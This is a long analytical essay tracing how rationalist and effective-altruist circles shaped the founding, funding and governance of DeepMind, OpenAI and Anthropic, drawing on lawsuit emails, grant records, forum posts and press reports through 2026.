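Musk became concerned about AI partly through DeepMind. In the usual account, Hassabis visited Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in 2012, and the two discussed their ambitions over lunch. Musk described a colony on Mars as a refuge if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that a superintelligent machine could follow people there. Musk apparently hadn't considered this, and he later said that he bought his small stake in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, not to make money. The two men knew each other through Thiel, so Yudkowsky's 2010 introduction contributed indirectly to this conversation, but the warning came from Hassabis.

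In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. The book argues that a machine far more capable than people might pursue aims nobody intended, and that whoever built the first one might gain a large enough lead to control everyone else. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman read it too. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' messages compiled for LessWrong, says both men met Bostrom at least once in 2015.

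It is debatable whether Bostrom's influence counts as the rationalists' influence. He drew on Yudkowsky's work, and the two shared colleagues and donors. But he had been publishing on superintelligence since the 1990s, before the Singularity Institute existed, and would probably have written a book like *Superintelligence* without it. His case fits the view that rationalism and modern AI development came from the same culture at least as well as the view that the rationalist movement spread its ideas.

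The Future of Life Institute was more clearly influenced by Yudkowsky's circle. Its co-founders included Jaan Tallinn, who had learned about AI safety from the Singularity Institute. In January 2015 it held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, whose guests included Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who became OpenAI's chief scientist. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research soon afterwards. He had already made his fear of AI public, so the conference can't have caused it, but it helped make the fear respectable among working AI researchers. Any new laboratory that put safety in its mission would have to hire from that group.

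Altman may have first encountered these ideas through Thiel, his friend and mentor, which would link him indirectly to Yudkowsky. Hagey's biography describes Altman and Thiel discussing DeepMind. In February 2014, a month after Google bought DeepMind, Altman wrote in a blog post that AI was the trend people were probably ignoring. But he could have become interested in AI without Thiel, since he invested in start-ups for a living and could hardly have missed the price Google had just paid.

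Brockman had the most direct contact with rationalist ideas. He ran a reading group on Yudkowsky's Sequences at Stripe, the payments company where he was chief technology officer before OpenAI, so he knew Yudkowsky's arguments and liked them enough to promote them to his colleagues. He also did much of OpenAI's early recruiting, so his beliefs mattered. The reading group is weaker evidence about why he wanted to build AGI, since the Sequences are mostly about how to reason, and someone already interested in thinking machines would have been more likely than most to join a discussion of them.

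Some people also reached the subject without any of these contacts. Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who later sat on OpenAI's board, testified that she had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* at thirteen and then reread it ten or fifteen times (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Shane Legg took his forecast from the same book.

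### The fear of Google

In his first message to Musk about the project in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, dated 25 May 2015, Altman wrote that he had concluded it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed that the new laboratory try to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement".

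Altman also proposed a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the main backer of Open Philanthropy. None of the last three became a director. Altman was looking for philanthropists with technology fortunes, and all three fit that description, so Moskovitz's inclusion is weak evidence of effective altruism's role in the founding.

Musk was at least as preoccupied with DeepMind. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes a November 2015 email in which he suggested naming the lab "Freemind", to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He added that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, he should act on that belief. Three months later he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very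 bad news if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won.

In court, Musk and Altman both gave Google a central role in OpenAI's founding. Musk said OpenAI came about essentially because of an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported his complaint that Google at the time had all the money, computers and talent. Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

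Ideas about AI risk were part of the rivalry with Google. Google's lead frightened Musk and Altman because they thought AGI was possible, might come fairly soon, and could give its owner enormous power, not just better software to sell. *Superintelligence* had made that argument the year before OpenAI was founded, but so had a good deal of older science fiction, and Musk's own image for the danger came from Tolkien.

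There is some doubt about how deeply Altman held these beliefs. He was writing to Musk, a billionaire who had already called AI a threat to humanity, and opening with the question of whether anyone could stop it was a good way to get his attention. In September 2017, during a dispute over who would control a planned for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman to ask, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. But they told Musk that they shared his concern that their rival Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship".

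The community's largest contribution to the founding may therefore have been its earlier help to DeepMind, though nobody intended it. Even so, Google would have been formidable without DeepMind, so OpenAI might still have been founded. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000, and OpenAI had 600. DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Google Brain to build AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Google's hardware advantage did not come from DeepMind, and Sutskever had been working at Google itself, not at DeepMind, before he left for OpenAI.

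DeepMind added an openly declared attempt to build AGI under one identifiable leader. Without it, Musk might have found Google's research impressive but not sinister, and might not have promised a nonprofit whatever money others failed to provide. Other people would still have started AI companies in 2015 or 2016, but a laboratory founded expressly to keep Google from controlling AGI seems less likely.

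### A founding plan that rationalists disliked

OpenAI's plan in 2015 did not resemble the community's advice, which suggests that the community supplied some of OpenAI's fears but not its plan. Musk's draft of the public announcement promised to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible", as an extension of individual human wills, and Altman's version kept the idea. Musk and Altman wanted to prevent any one person or company from having AGI to itself, and paid less attention to the possibility that nobody could control it.

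Within a week of the announcement, Slate Star Codex, one of the most widely read rationalist blogs, published a criticism titled "Should AI Be Open?". The post discussed the risk of a sudden jump from modest AI to superintelligence, which rationalists and transhumanists call a "hard takeoff". It argued that if this happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help the least scrupulous people with the most computers.

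On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email that linked to this post on a rationalist blog and called OpenAI's approach "actually very dangerous". The compilation on LessWrong hides the sender's name, but The Verge identifies him as Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Sutskever answered within the hour, summarised the hard-takeoff argument accurately, and said that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk replied, "Yup."

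This is some of the best evidence that the community's ideas had reached the founders, because Sutskever clearly didn't need them explained. It also suggests that by this time the ideas were widely known among people who wanted to build AGI. Both sides could use them while continuing to work on AGI.

The mission helped OpenAI hire against richer competitors, as Sutskever's remark about recruitment suggests. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers salaries of $175,000, and raised them by $100,000 the day after the launch because Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counteroffers. By Brockman's account, Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founders, had a verbal offer of around $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Altman told Musk that the team was in good spirits because DeepMind's offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side. People who accept a large pay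 cut for a cause must care about it. But the cause described to them was AI for everybody's benefit, free of the need to make a profit, which a researcher could find attractive without having heard of Yudkowsky.

OpenAI's language later moved closer to the community's. In its charter of April 2018, the company committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It also warned of a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. Neither idea appears in the draft announcements of 2015. By 2018 OpenAI had a safety team with close ties to effective altruism and a leading effective altruist on its board, so the change may reflect their influence. Any such influence would have shaped the company's character more than two years after its founding.

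### Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky

The strongest statement that Yudkowsky mattered comes from Sam Altman. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) quotes his tweet of 3 February 2023, which said that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

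Altman decided to start OpenAI, so his account of that decision is first-hand. His remarks about DeepMind also match other accounts of the introduction to Thiel. A chief executive has little ordinary business reason to share credit for his company with an outsider.

On the other hand, Yudkowsky was the best-known person warning that companies like Altman's would kill everyone. Altman may have been taunting him by saying he had done more than anyone to bring AGI closer, and he risked nothing by saying it. The line about the Nobel Peace Prize suggests that Altman was enjoying himself. Later that month, Altman posted a photograph of himself with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, without explanation.

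Altman also gave this kind of credit freely when dealing with critics. Fifteen days after the tweet, he privately texted Musk, who had been attacking OpenAI in public. Fortune (2026) quotes the message as "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you", and The Tech Emails Files, an archive of documents from lawsuits, dates it to 18 February. The archive also has an undated text in which Altman asks Zilis whether it would be a good idea to tweet something nice about Musk.

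Both statements could be true, since an event can have several necessary causes. But the evidence for Musk is much stronger. He wrote much of the mission statement, called wavering recruits, guaranteed the money and made the project famous. There is no comparable record for Yudkowsky. In December 2022 he tweeted that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met, so any influence on Altman must have come through his writing or through other people. Neither his name nor Bostrom's appears in the 2015 emails that the lawsuit made public. That is only weak evidence against his influence, because the emails are mostly about pay, governance and publicity, and people don't usually mention what they've read when discussing those subjects.

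Altman's tweet is best read as a sincere observation exaggerated for a joke. "Got many of us interested in AGI" is believable, at least for Brockman. "Critical in the decision to start openai" could be true by way of DeepMind or Brockman's convictions, or because Altman found the essays persuasive when he was deciding, but he doesn't say which. "More than anyone else" would put Yudkowsky ahead of Hinton, Hassabis and Sutskever, and a tweet isn't enough evidence for that.

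### What Open Philanthropy's $30 million bought

Effective altruists' main financial link to OpenAI came later. According to its grant page, *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy donated $30 million in a grant awarded in March 2017, paid at $10 million a year for three years. It received no shares. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

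OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership more than on what the money would fund. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, and it wanted to be close to such an organisation. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research and more study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis in 2015 on distributing AI broadly, but no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

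Open Philanthropy disclosed its close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Someone could reasonably see the grant as a transaction within one social circle. The ties also show that effective altruists had influence inside OpenAI before they gave it any money.

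The grant came fifteen months after OpenAI opened, so it can't have caused the founding. The founders weren't counting on it either, because they had already been promised much more. Brockman drafted an announcement that mentioned $100 million, but Musk told him to say $1 billion so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. The nonprofit received far less. Fortune (2024) reported that, by OpenAI's count, Musk gave under $45 million and everyone else gave over $90 million. Musk has publicly said he gave about $100 million, but his lawsuit concerned $38 million, according to California Insider.

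| Money for OpenAI | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge by the founders and other backers | December 2015 | $1 billion |
| Computing donated by Microsoft, as negotiated | 2016 | about $50 million |
| Open Philanthropy's grant | from March 2017 | $30 million |
| All donations to the nonprofit, by OpenAI's count | from 2016 | roughly $135 million |
| Microsoft's first investment | July 2019 | $1 billion |

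Open Philanthropy thus supplied a little over a fifth of what the nonprofit raised, a much larger share than its contribution would have been of the $1 billion pledged. OpenAI's tax return for 2017 lists about $33 million in revenue, so a $10 million payment was a substantial part of a year's income, even allowing for the Musk gifts that passed through another nonprofit. Musk gave $16 million that year, but he then began withholding his quarterly donations during the quarrel over control, which made a reliable second donor more valuable.

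Even so, the grant was small compared with what OpenAI thought it needed. OpenAI later wrote that it realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. Microsoft's first investment was more than thirty times as large as the grant. Without Open Philanthropy's grant, OpenAI would probably have gone to investors somewhat sooner or pressed its other donors harder.

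Open Philanthropy also had a chance to affect OpenAI's structure, but its preference for a nonprofit did not prevail for long. In September 2017 Zilis told Musk that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and had perhaps offered substantially more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. The for-profit plan collapsed that month because Musk and the others could not agree on who would be in charge. Eighteen months later Altman set up a company that limited its investors' profits and put it under the control of the nonprofit's board, whose eight members included Karnofsky.

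### The removal and return of Altman

In November 2023, four of the board's six members voted to dismiss Altman. They were Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year that Karnofsky left. McCauley had been a director since 2018 and had also served on the board of an effective-altruist charity. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was back, and Toner and McCauley were leaving the board.

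Testimony suggests that the directors removed Altman because of his conduct, although many people at the time saw it as an attempt by effective altruists to slow down AI. Toner said that it began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman, and that the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour involving "honesty and candor". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been considering those concerns for about a year. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lying and resistance to oversight, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The directors had some reason to prefer this explanation, because it sounds better in court than a philosophical objection to the company's product. But Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had wanted Altman back, also testified that he did not always tell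 the truth.

Safety was still part of the reason for the dismissal. McCauley said that the board doubted its ability to oversee the for-profit company just when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director who expects AGI to be dangerous has more reason than most to object to being misled by the person building it. The two directors with ties to effective altruism may therefore have been more willing to act on Sutskever's complaint, but they couldn't have dismissed anyone without him and D'Angelo.

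Their everyday influence seems to have been slight. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the product that started the commercial race. Robertson and colleagues reported that she told the court she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. A board seat was what Open Philanthropy had wanted from its grant six years earlier. By 2022, board members could remove the chief executive but apparently had little say over what he released.

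According to Hagey, Thiel warned Altman about the effective altruists over dinner shortly before the dismissal, saying that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company" to believe in that stuff. But after the dismissal, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. If half the staff had put Yudkowsky's fears above everything else, many of them would probably have backed the board, which said it was defending the mission.

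The letter doesn't prove that the employees had no such fears. They stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed, their colleagues could see who had signed, and the board never properly explained its decision. Someone could agree with *Superintelligence* and still think the directors had behaved badly. Murati, who thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", said the board had not followed a process people could trust. Many of the employees most worried about AI had also left with the Amodeis almost three years before. But if Thiel meant that the beliefs would govern what people did when their jobs and shares were at stake, he was wrong about most of the employees.

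Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for AGI, was worried about the replacement directors and testified that they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had disbanded her team, along with the one responsible for keeping superintelligent systems under human control, and she left the company.

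## Is Anthropic a product of effective altruism?

Several of Anthropic's founders were involved in effective altruism years before they started the company, and rich members of the movement supplied most of its funding for the first two years. Neither was true of DeepMind or OpenAI, so Anthropic is the best place to look for the movement's direct influence.

### The founders' ties to the movement

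Dario Amodei followed GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky's charity evaluator, before effective altruism had a name. His sister Daniela recalled on a podcast that he was "a very early GiveWell fan" in about 2007 or 2008. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), a post on the movement's main discussion site, the Effective Altruism Forum, lists this and other ties. Dario wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. He later shared a house with Karnofsky while advising Open Philanthropy.

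Daniela Amodei married Karnofsky in 2017. A commenter under burner2's post quotes their wedding page, which described them as "both excited about effective altruism" and asked guests to donate to charities that GiveWell recommended. Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Jack Clark, another founder, also signed the pledge. Ben Mann, who has been at Anthropic since it began, published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Amanda Askell, an early employee, was the 67th person to sign the pledge and had been married to William MacAskill, who helped start the movement.

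Neither burner2 nor Transformer lists such specific ties for the remaining founders, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah, except that all the founders promised to give away 80% of their stock or wealth. The documented ties are therefore strongest for the two people who run the company.

These ties are old enough to have influenced Anthropic's founding, but many of them concern charity more than AI. In 2008 Dario Amodei was a physics student who liked GiveWell's calculations, but those calculations compared charities that help poor people and gave him no reason to fear superintelligence. The same analytical temperament could have drawn him to GiveWell and, separately, to AI, as the common-origin explanation would predict. He also influenced the movement by advising Open Philanthropy.

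### Why they left OpenAI

In an interview with Fortune (2023), Dario Amodei said that a group within OpenAI came to believe strongly in two ideas after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, the company's early language models. One was that models would keep improving as they got more computing power. The other was that scale alone would not give a model good values, so somebody also had to work on alignment. The people who held both beliefs trusted one another and left together.

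The group's belief in scale was a technical judgement based on its own experiments. Yudkowsky's circle had been arguing for the belief about alignment since the early 2000s, and by 2020 that belief was also the main reason effective altruists gave for working on AI.

Amodei's account leaves out the quarrels at OpenAI. A *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima attributes the departure to safety concerns but also to "personal wounds" and disputes over power and credit. According to The Decoder, which summarised the *Journal*'s reporting, Amodei tried to minimise Greg Brockman's influence over the language models and felt sidelined by OpenAI's leaders, who, for example, left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

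Brockman knew Yudkowsky's essays well, so familiarity with the community's ideas does not fully explain the split. Talented employees who fall out with their managers often start competing companies, and this group might have done so without any common philosophy. But effective altruism gave some of them a shared reason to think that control of the technology mattered enormously, and it connected them with wealthy people who agreed.

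### The first $704 million

In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) made its first funding announcement, for a $124 million round led by Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier invested in DeepMind. Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (a foundation close to effective altruism), the investor James McClave, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also took part. Anthropic did not say how much each invested. Together they supplied all the money it was known to have raised by then, though Schmidt was not an effective altruist.

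Anthropic announced a much larger second round, of $580 million, in April 2022, when it had about 40 employees. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. He was then effective altruism's most famous donor and had gone into finance to earn money for its causes. The other named investors were Tallinn, McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh.

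FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, according to a report carried by the American Bankruptcy Institute. The report dates the investment to 2021, so FTX may have committed the money some time before Anthropic announced it. If all of it went into the second round, FTX supplied 86% of that round and 71% of the $704 million Anthropic had raised by the time the round closed. The first round, including whatever Tallinn and Moskovitz invested, made up another 18% of the total.

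Much larger investments soon followed. In September 2023 Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion, and the following month Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a single private round in May and June 2026 raised $45.7 billion. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public that October. In November it sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each.

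| Later money | Date | Amount | First two rounds as a share of this amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's and Google's commitments | September and October 2023 | up to $6 billion | about 12% |
| Largest private round | May and June 2026 | $45.7 billion | 1.5% |
| Everything raised before the public offering | by October 2026 | $141 billion | 0.5% |
| Public offering | November 2026 | about $81 billion | 0.9% |

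Effective altruists supplied a very small part of the money Anthropic has raised. But early investors pay much less for each share, because they take the risk that the company will fail. FTX's $500 million investment still amounted to about 7.8% of Anthropic in early 2024, after later investors had diluted it. The $81 billion offering involved less than 6% of the company, based on Lichtenberg's estimate of about 16.9 billion total shares.

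Anthropic's early funding also made its later funding possible. When Amazon and Google made their large commitments in 2023, they could examine a working model, Claude, and a research team that had been together for more than two years, while investors in 2021 had only the founders' record at OpenAI. Dario Amodei said in 2021 that he expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term", and investors who cared about the mission were more likely to accept this than those who wanted early sales.

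### Who else would have paid?

Anj Midha, an early investor who introduced the founders to venture capitalists, says that almost all refused to invest. The podcast 20VC (2026) advertised its interview with Midha by mentioning "the 21 VCs who said 'No'". Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, a summary of the interview, says that 21 of 22 firms turned the company down and that most asked what GPT-3 was. The founders had hoped for $500 million but lowered their target to $100 million.

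This is better evidence than exists for DeepMind, but it still comes from a man whose reputation depends on having seen what others missed. His page at the venture firm a16z, which includes the claim that most of the industry doubted the scaling laws would hold, makes the same point in his favour. One person also chose the sample of 22 firms. Schmidt was willing to invest, had the money, and had the technical background to understand what the founders were proposing.

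By early 2022 other investors had become interested in language models. Cohere, a Canadian company co-founded by a former Google researcher, raised $125 million that February in a round led by the investment firm Tiger Global. A few months later Inflection, co-founded by Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, raised about $225 million. Neither company depended on effective altruists' money. Anthropic's founders had at least as strong a record, so they could probably have raised a similar amount, but either amount was less than half of what FTX put into Anthropic.

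Anthropic would therefore have struggled to raise as much money elsewhere, but it probably would have survived without FTX's investment. It would have had to train smaller models or look for a large technology partner sooner. Google was already a possible partner, and in early 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Google had invested about $300 million. A similar deal a year earlier might have given Google more influence over Anthropic, which would have had fewer alternatives.

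The first round was different because few investors in 2021 understood the plan. Tallinn and Moskovitz already believed that advanced AI was coming and would be dangerous, so they could see why a laboratory without a product might be important. If only FTX had been missing, Anthropic would still have had these two men, and either might have invested more. Without the whole effective altruism movement, it would have lacked most of the named investors in both rounds and might have started with a fraction of the money.

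Bankman-Fried may also have had an ordinary financial motive. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold two-thirds of its Anthropic stake in 2024 for $884 million, more than twice what he had paid for those shares, according to Unchained's calculation. But few commercial investors were backing Anthropic in 2021, and his beliefs about AI help explain why he did.

The movement also supplied people. Its career advisers recommended jobs at Anthropic, and according to burner2, many early and senior employees identified as effective altruists or had worked for the movement's organisations. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, asked forum members what would have happened without the early investments. In reply, Ryan Greenblatt argued that in OpenAI's case the money was much less important than the effective altruists who worked there. The same could easily be true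 of Anthropic, because a few good recruits make a large difference in a company of 40 people, and a company can't always find them even with investors' money.

### How the founders describe the connection now

Anthropic's leaders have played down their links to the movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and didn't identify with "that terminology", which she had the impression was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

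burner2 called it dishonest to suggest that there were no strong ties. Among the evidence was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. In March 2025 its members were the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long funded. Another forum member, Ben West, was more worried about the consequences for the movement. If organisations take staff and money from a community without acknowledging it, he argued, people will put too little into keeping that community going.

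An Anthropic employee who posts as RavenclawPrefect gave the most useful reply. RavenclawPrefect identifies as an effective altruist, knows many colleagues who do too, and found the *Wired* quotations misleading when read alone. The reply described Anthropic as "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but vastly less so than the movement's own organisations. RavenclawPrefect also pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from people associated with effective altruism, so the connection has not been purely an advantage.

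The company had an obvious reason to distance itself from effective altruism. FTX collapsed in November 2022, a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and many people in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruists for Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI. A company selling software to large businesses gains little from either association. Daniela Amodei may also have sincerely stopped using the label. Some forum members thought it unkind to quote her wedding page against her, but the page is better evidence about the founding than the interview, because she endorsed effective altruism on it three years before leaving OpenAI, when she had no company to protect.

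### Who owns and controls Anthropic

When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, each of its seven co-founders held about 1.4% of the company, or roughly 10% in total. They control far more of the votes because all seven belong to Founder LLC, a company that owns a single special share carrying 50.1% of the voting power (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

Anthropic's largest outside investors have little say in the company. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8% by converting the rest of its loans into shares. The two companies' Anthropic shares generally carry no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

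Founders of other technology companies have also kept control after selling shares to the public, as Mark Zuckerberg did at Facebook, so the special share is no sign of effective altruism. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more unusual. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trust elects a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz, a blogger from the rationalist community, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks it resembles a body for good corporate governance more than one for AI safety.

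The movement therefore doesn't control Anthropic. Its influence depends mostly on what seven people believe, and they are free to change their minds. Mann, whose old blog post is the plainest declaration of effective altruism by anyone present at the founding, is not among the seven, though there is no sign that his views had anything to do with his absence. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

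### Money flowing back to the movement

The founders' promised donations are now worth far more than effective altruists ever invested. At the offer price of $83, the seven founders' 1.69 billion shares were worth about $140 billion, and the 80% they promised to give away was worth about $112 billion. In March 2026, Transformer had estimated these donations at $37.8 billion, already nearly ten times what Open Philanthropy had given away in its history.

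Employees have made promises too. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that about half its staff take part in a programme that matches donations of stock. The company has also set aside 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund. Anthropic says that this fund and the promises by founders and employees together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good.

Much of this money may go elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists helping workers who lose out because of AI as one possible use of the fund, a cause with no special connection to effective altruism. The founders can choose their own causes, and a public giving pledge is not legally binding. Even so, The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* predicts that the movement will gain enormously from AI companies' share sales.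 Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* reports that charities have been talking to potential donors and preparing for the money.

Early investors may also give more. One forum member guessed in 2025 that Moskovitz could have made as much from Anthropic as from Asana, the software company he founded after Facebook. FTX is an exception because its bankruptcy estate sold its stake to outside investors.

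Present-day links are therefore a poor guide to the company's origins. According to Transformer, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective-altruist conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Three of them were recruiters. The headcount doesn't show how many of the others may have been effective altruists since before 2021, and how many may have become interested because their colleagues were, or because they suddenly had a lot of money to give away. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, so his job there can't have contributed to its founding, although his marriage and his friendship with Dario Amodei might have.

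A commenter called Jason warned on the forum that effective altruists who expect donations from Anthropic's staff have a reason to criticise the company less. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Charities without such a rule could come to depend on Anthropic's success. That would strengthen the company's ties to the movement, but it would not show how the company began.

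### Which causal claims hold for Anthropic

Effective altruism helped shape Anthropic's character. The founders say they promised to give away 80% of their stock when they started the company, and people from the movement helped govern it. Some of the founders had publicly committed to the movement's ideas years earlier, before they could profit from doing so. Researchers from the same technical culture without those commitments might have cared about safety, but they would have been unlikely to both make these promises and set up these institutions.

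The claim that the company would not exist without effective altruism is also probably true, if it means Anthropic as it was in 2021 and 2022. Its founders might well have left OpenAI anyway, since they believed in scaling and disliked how OpenAI treated them. But without effective altruists, they would have had much less money and found it harder to recruit people who shared their concerns. They might have started a smaller company or joined Google. The common-origin explanation accounts for the founders' interest in AI better than for their funding, because Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had beliefs about AI risk that most rich technologists did not share.

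Anthropic's founders helped develop the techniques behind GPT-3 at OpenAI before they started the company, so its founding can't explain those techniques. Anthropic's effect on the timing of AI development is harder to judge. It gave OpenAI and Google another well-funded competitor, but it released Claude to the public in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

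## What did people from these communities contribute inside the labs?

There seems to be no good count of how many people at the frontier labs came to AI through rationalism or effective altruism. The labs don't publish one. Both communities survey their members, but these surveys can at best estimate how many members work at labs, and they tend to miss people who no longer call themselves rationalists or effective altruists. To learn what share of a lab's staff they make up, somebody would have to survey the lab.

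### How people reached the labs

The nearest substitute is a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, which one of its grantmakers describes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. The funder asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and included AI lab employees, nonprofit staff and promising newcomers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours (a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism), 12% named effective altruism conferences, 11% named Yudkowsky's writing and 4% named Bostrom's.

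The funder chose respondents whose work it valued and wanted to evaluate its own grants, so it was likely to find that the groups it funded had mattered. It also didn't publish separate figures for lab employees. The survey is more useful for comparing one route with another. More than twice as many people named a university group (82) as named Yudkowsky's writing (37). By 2023, university groups were apparently directly recruiting more people than his writing was, though many groups discussed ideas he had helped to spread.

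The same grantmaker published a few career histories, and they don't all support the same explanation. Max decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, but he had no idea that anyone worked on this. Through the community, he turned a belief he already held into a job. The community looks more like a cause in Gabe's case. When he started at Harvard, he received a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival. He joined a weekly discussion, attended workshops and ran the student AI safety group, and several people eventually convinced him to join OpenAI.

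In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours lists its own career guidance as one way to bring people into the field. In *Sudhanshu Kasewa’s quick takes*, Kasewa, one of its advisers, reports having spoken to about 1,400 people. It is unclear how many of them went on to work at a frontier lab, or how many would have done so without the conversation.

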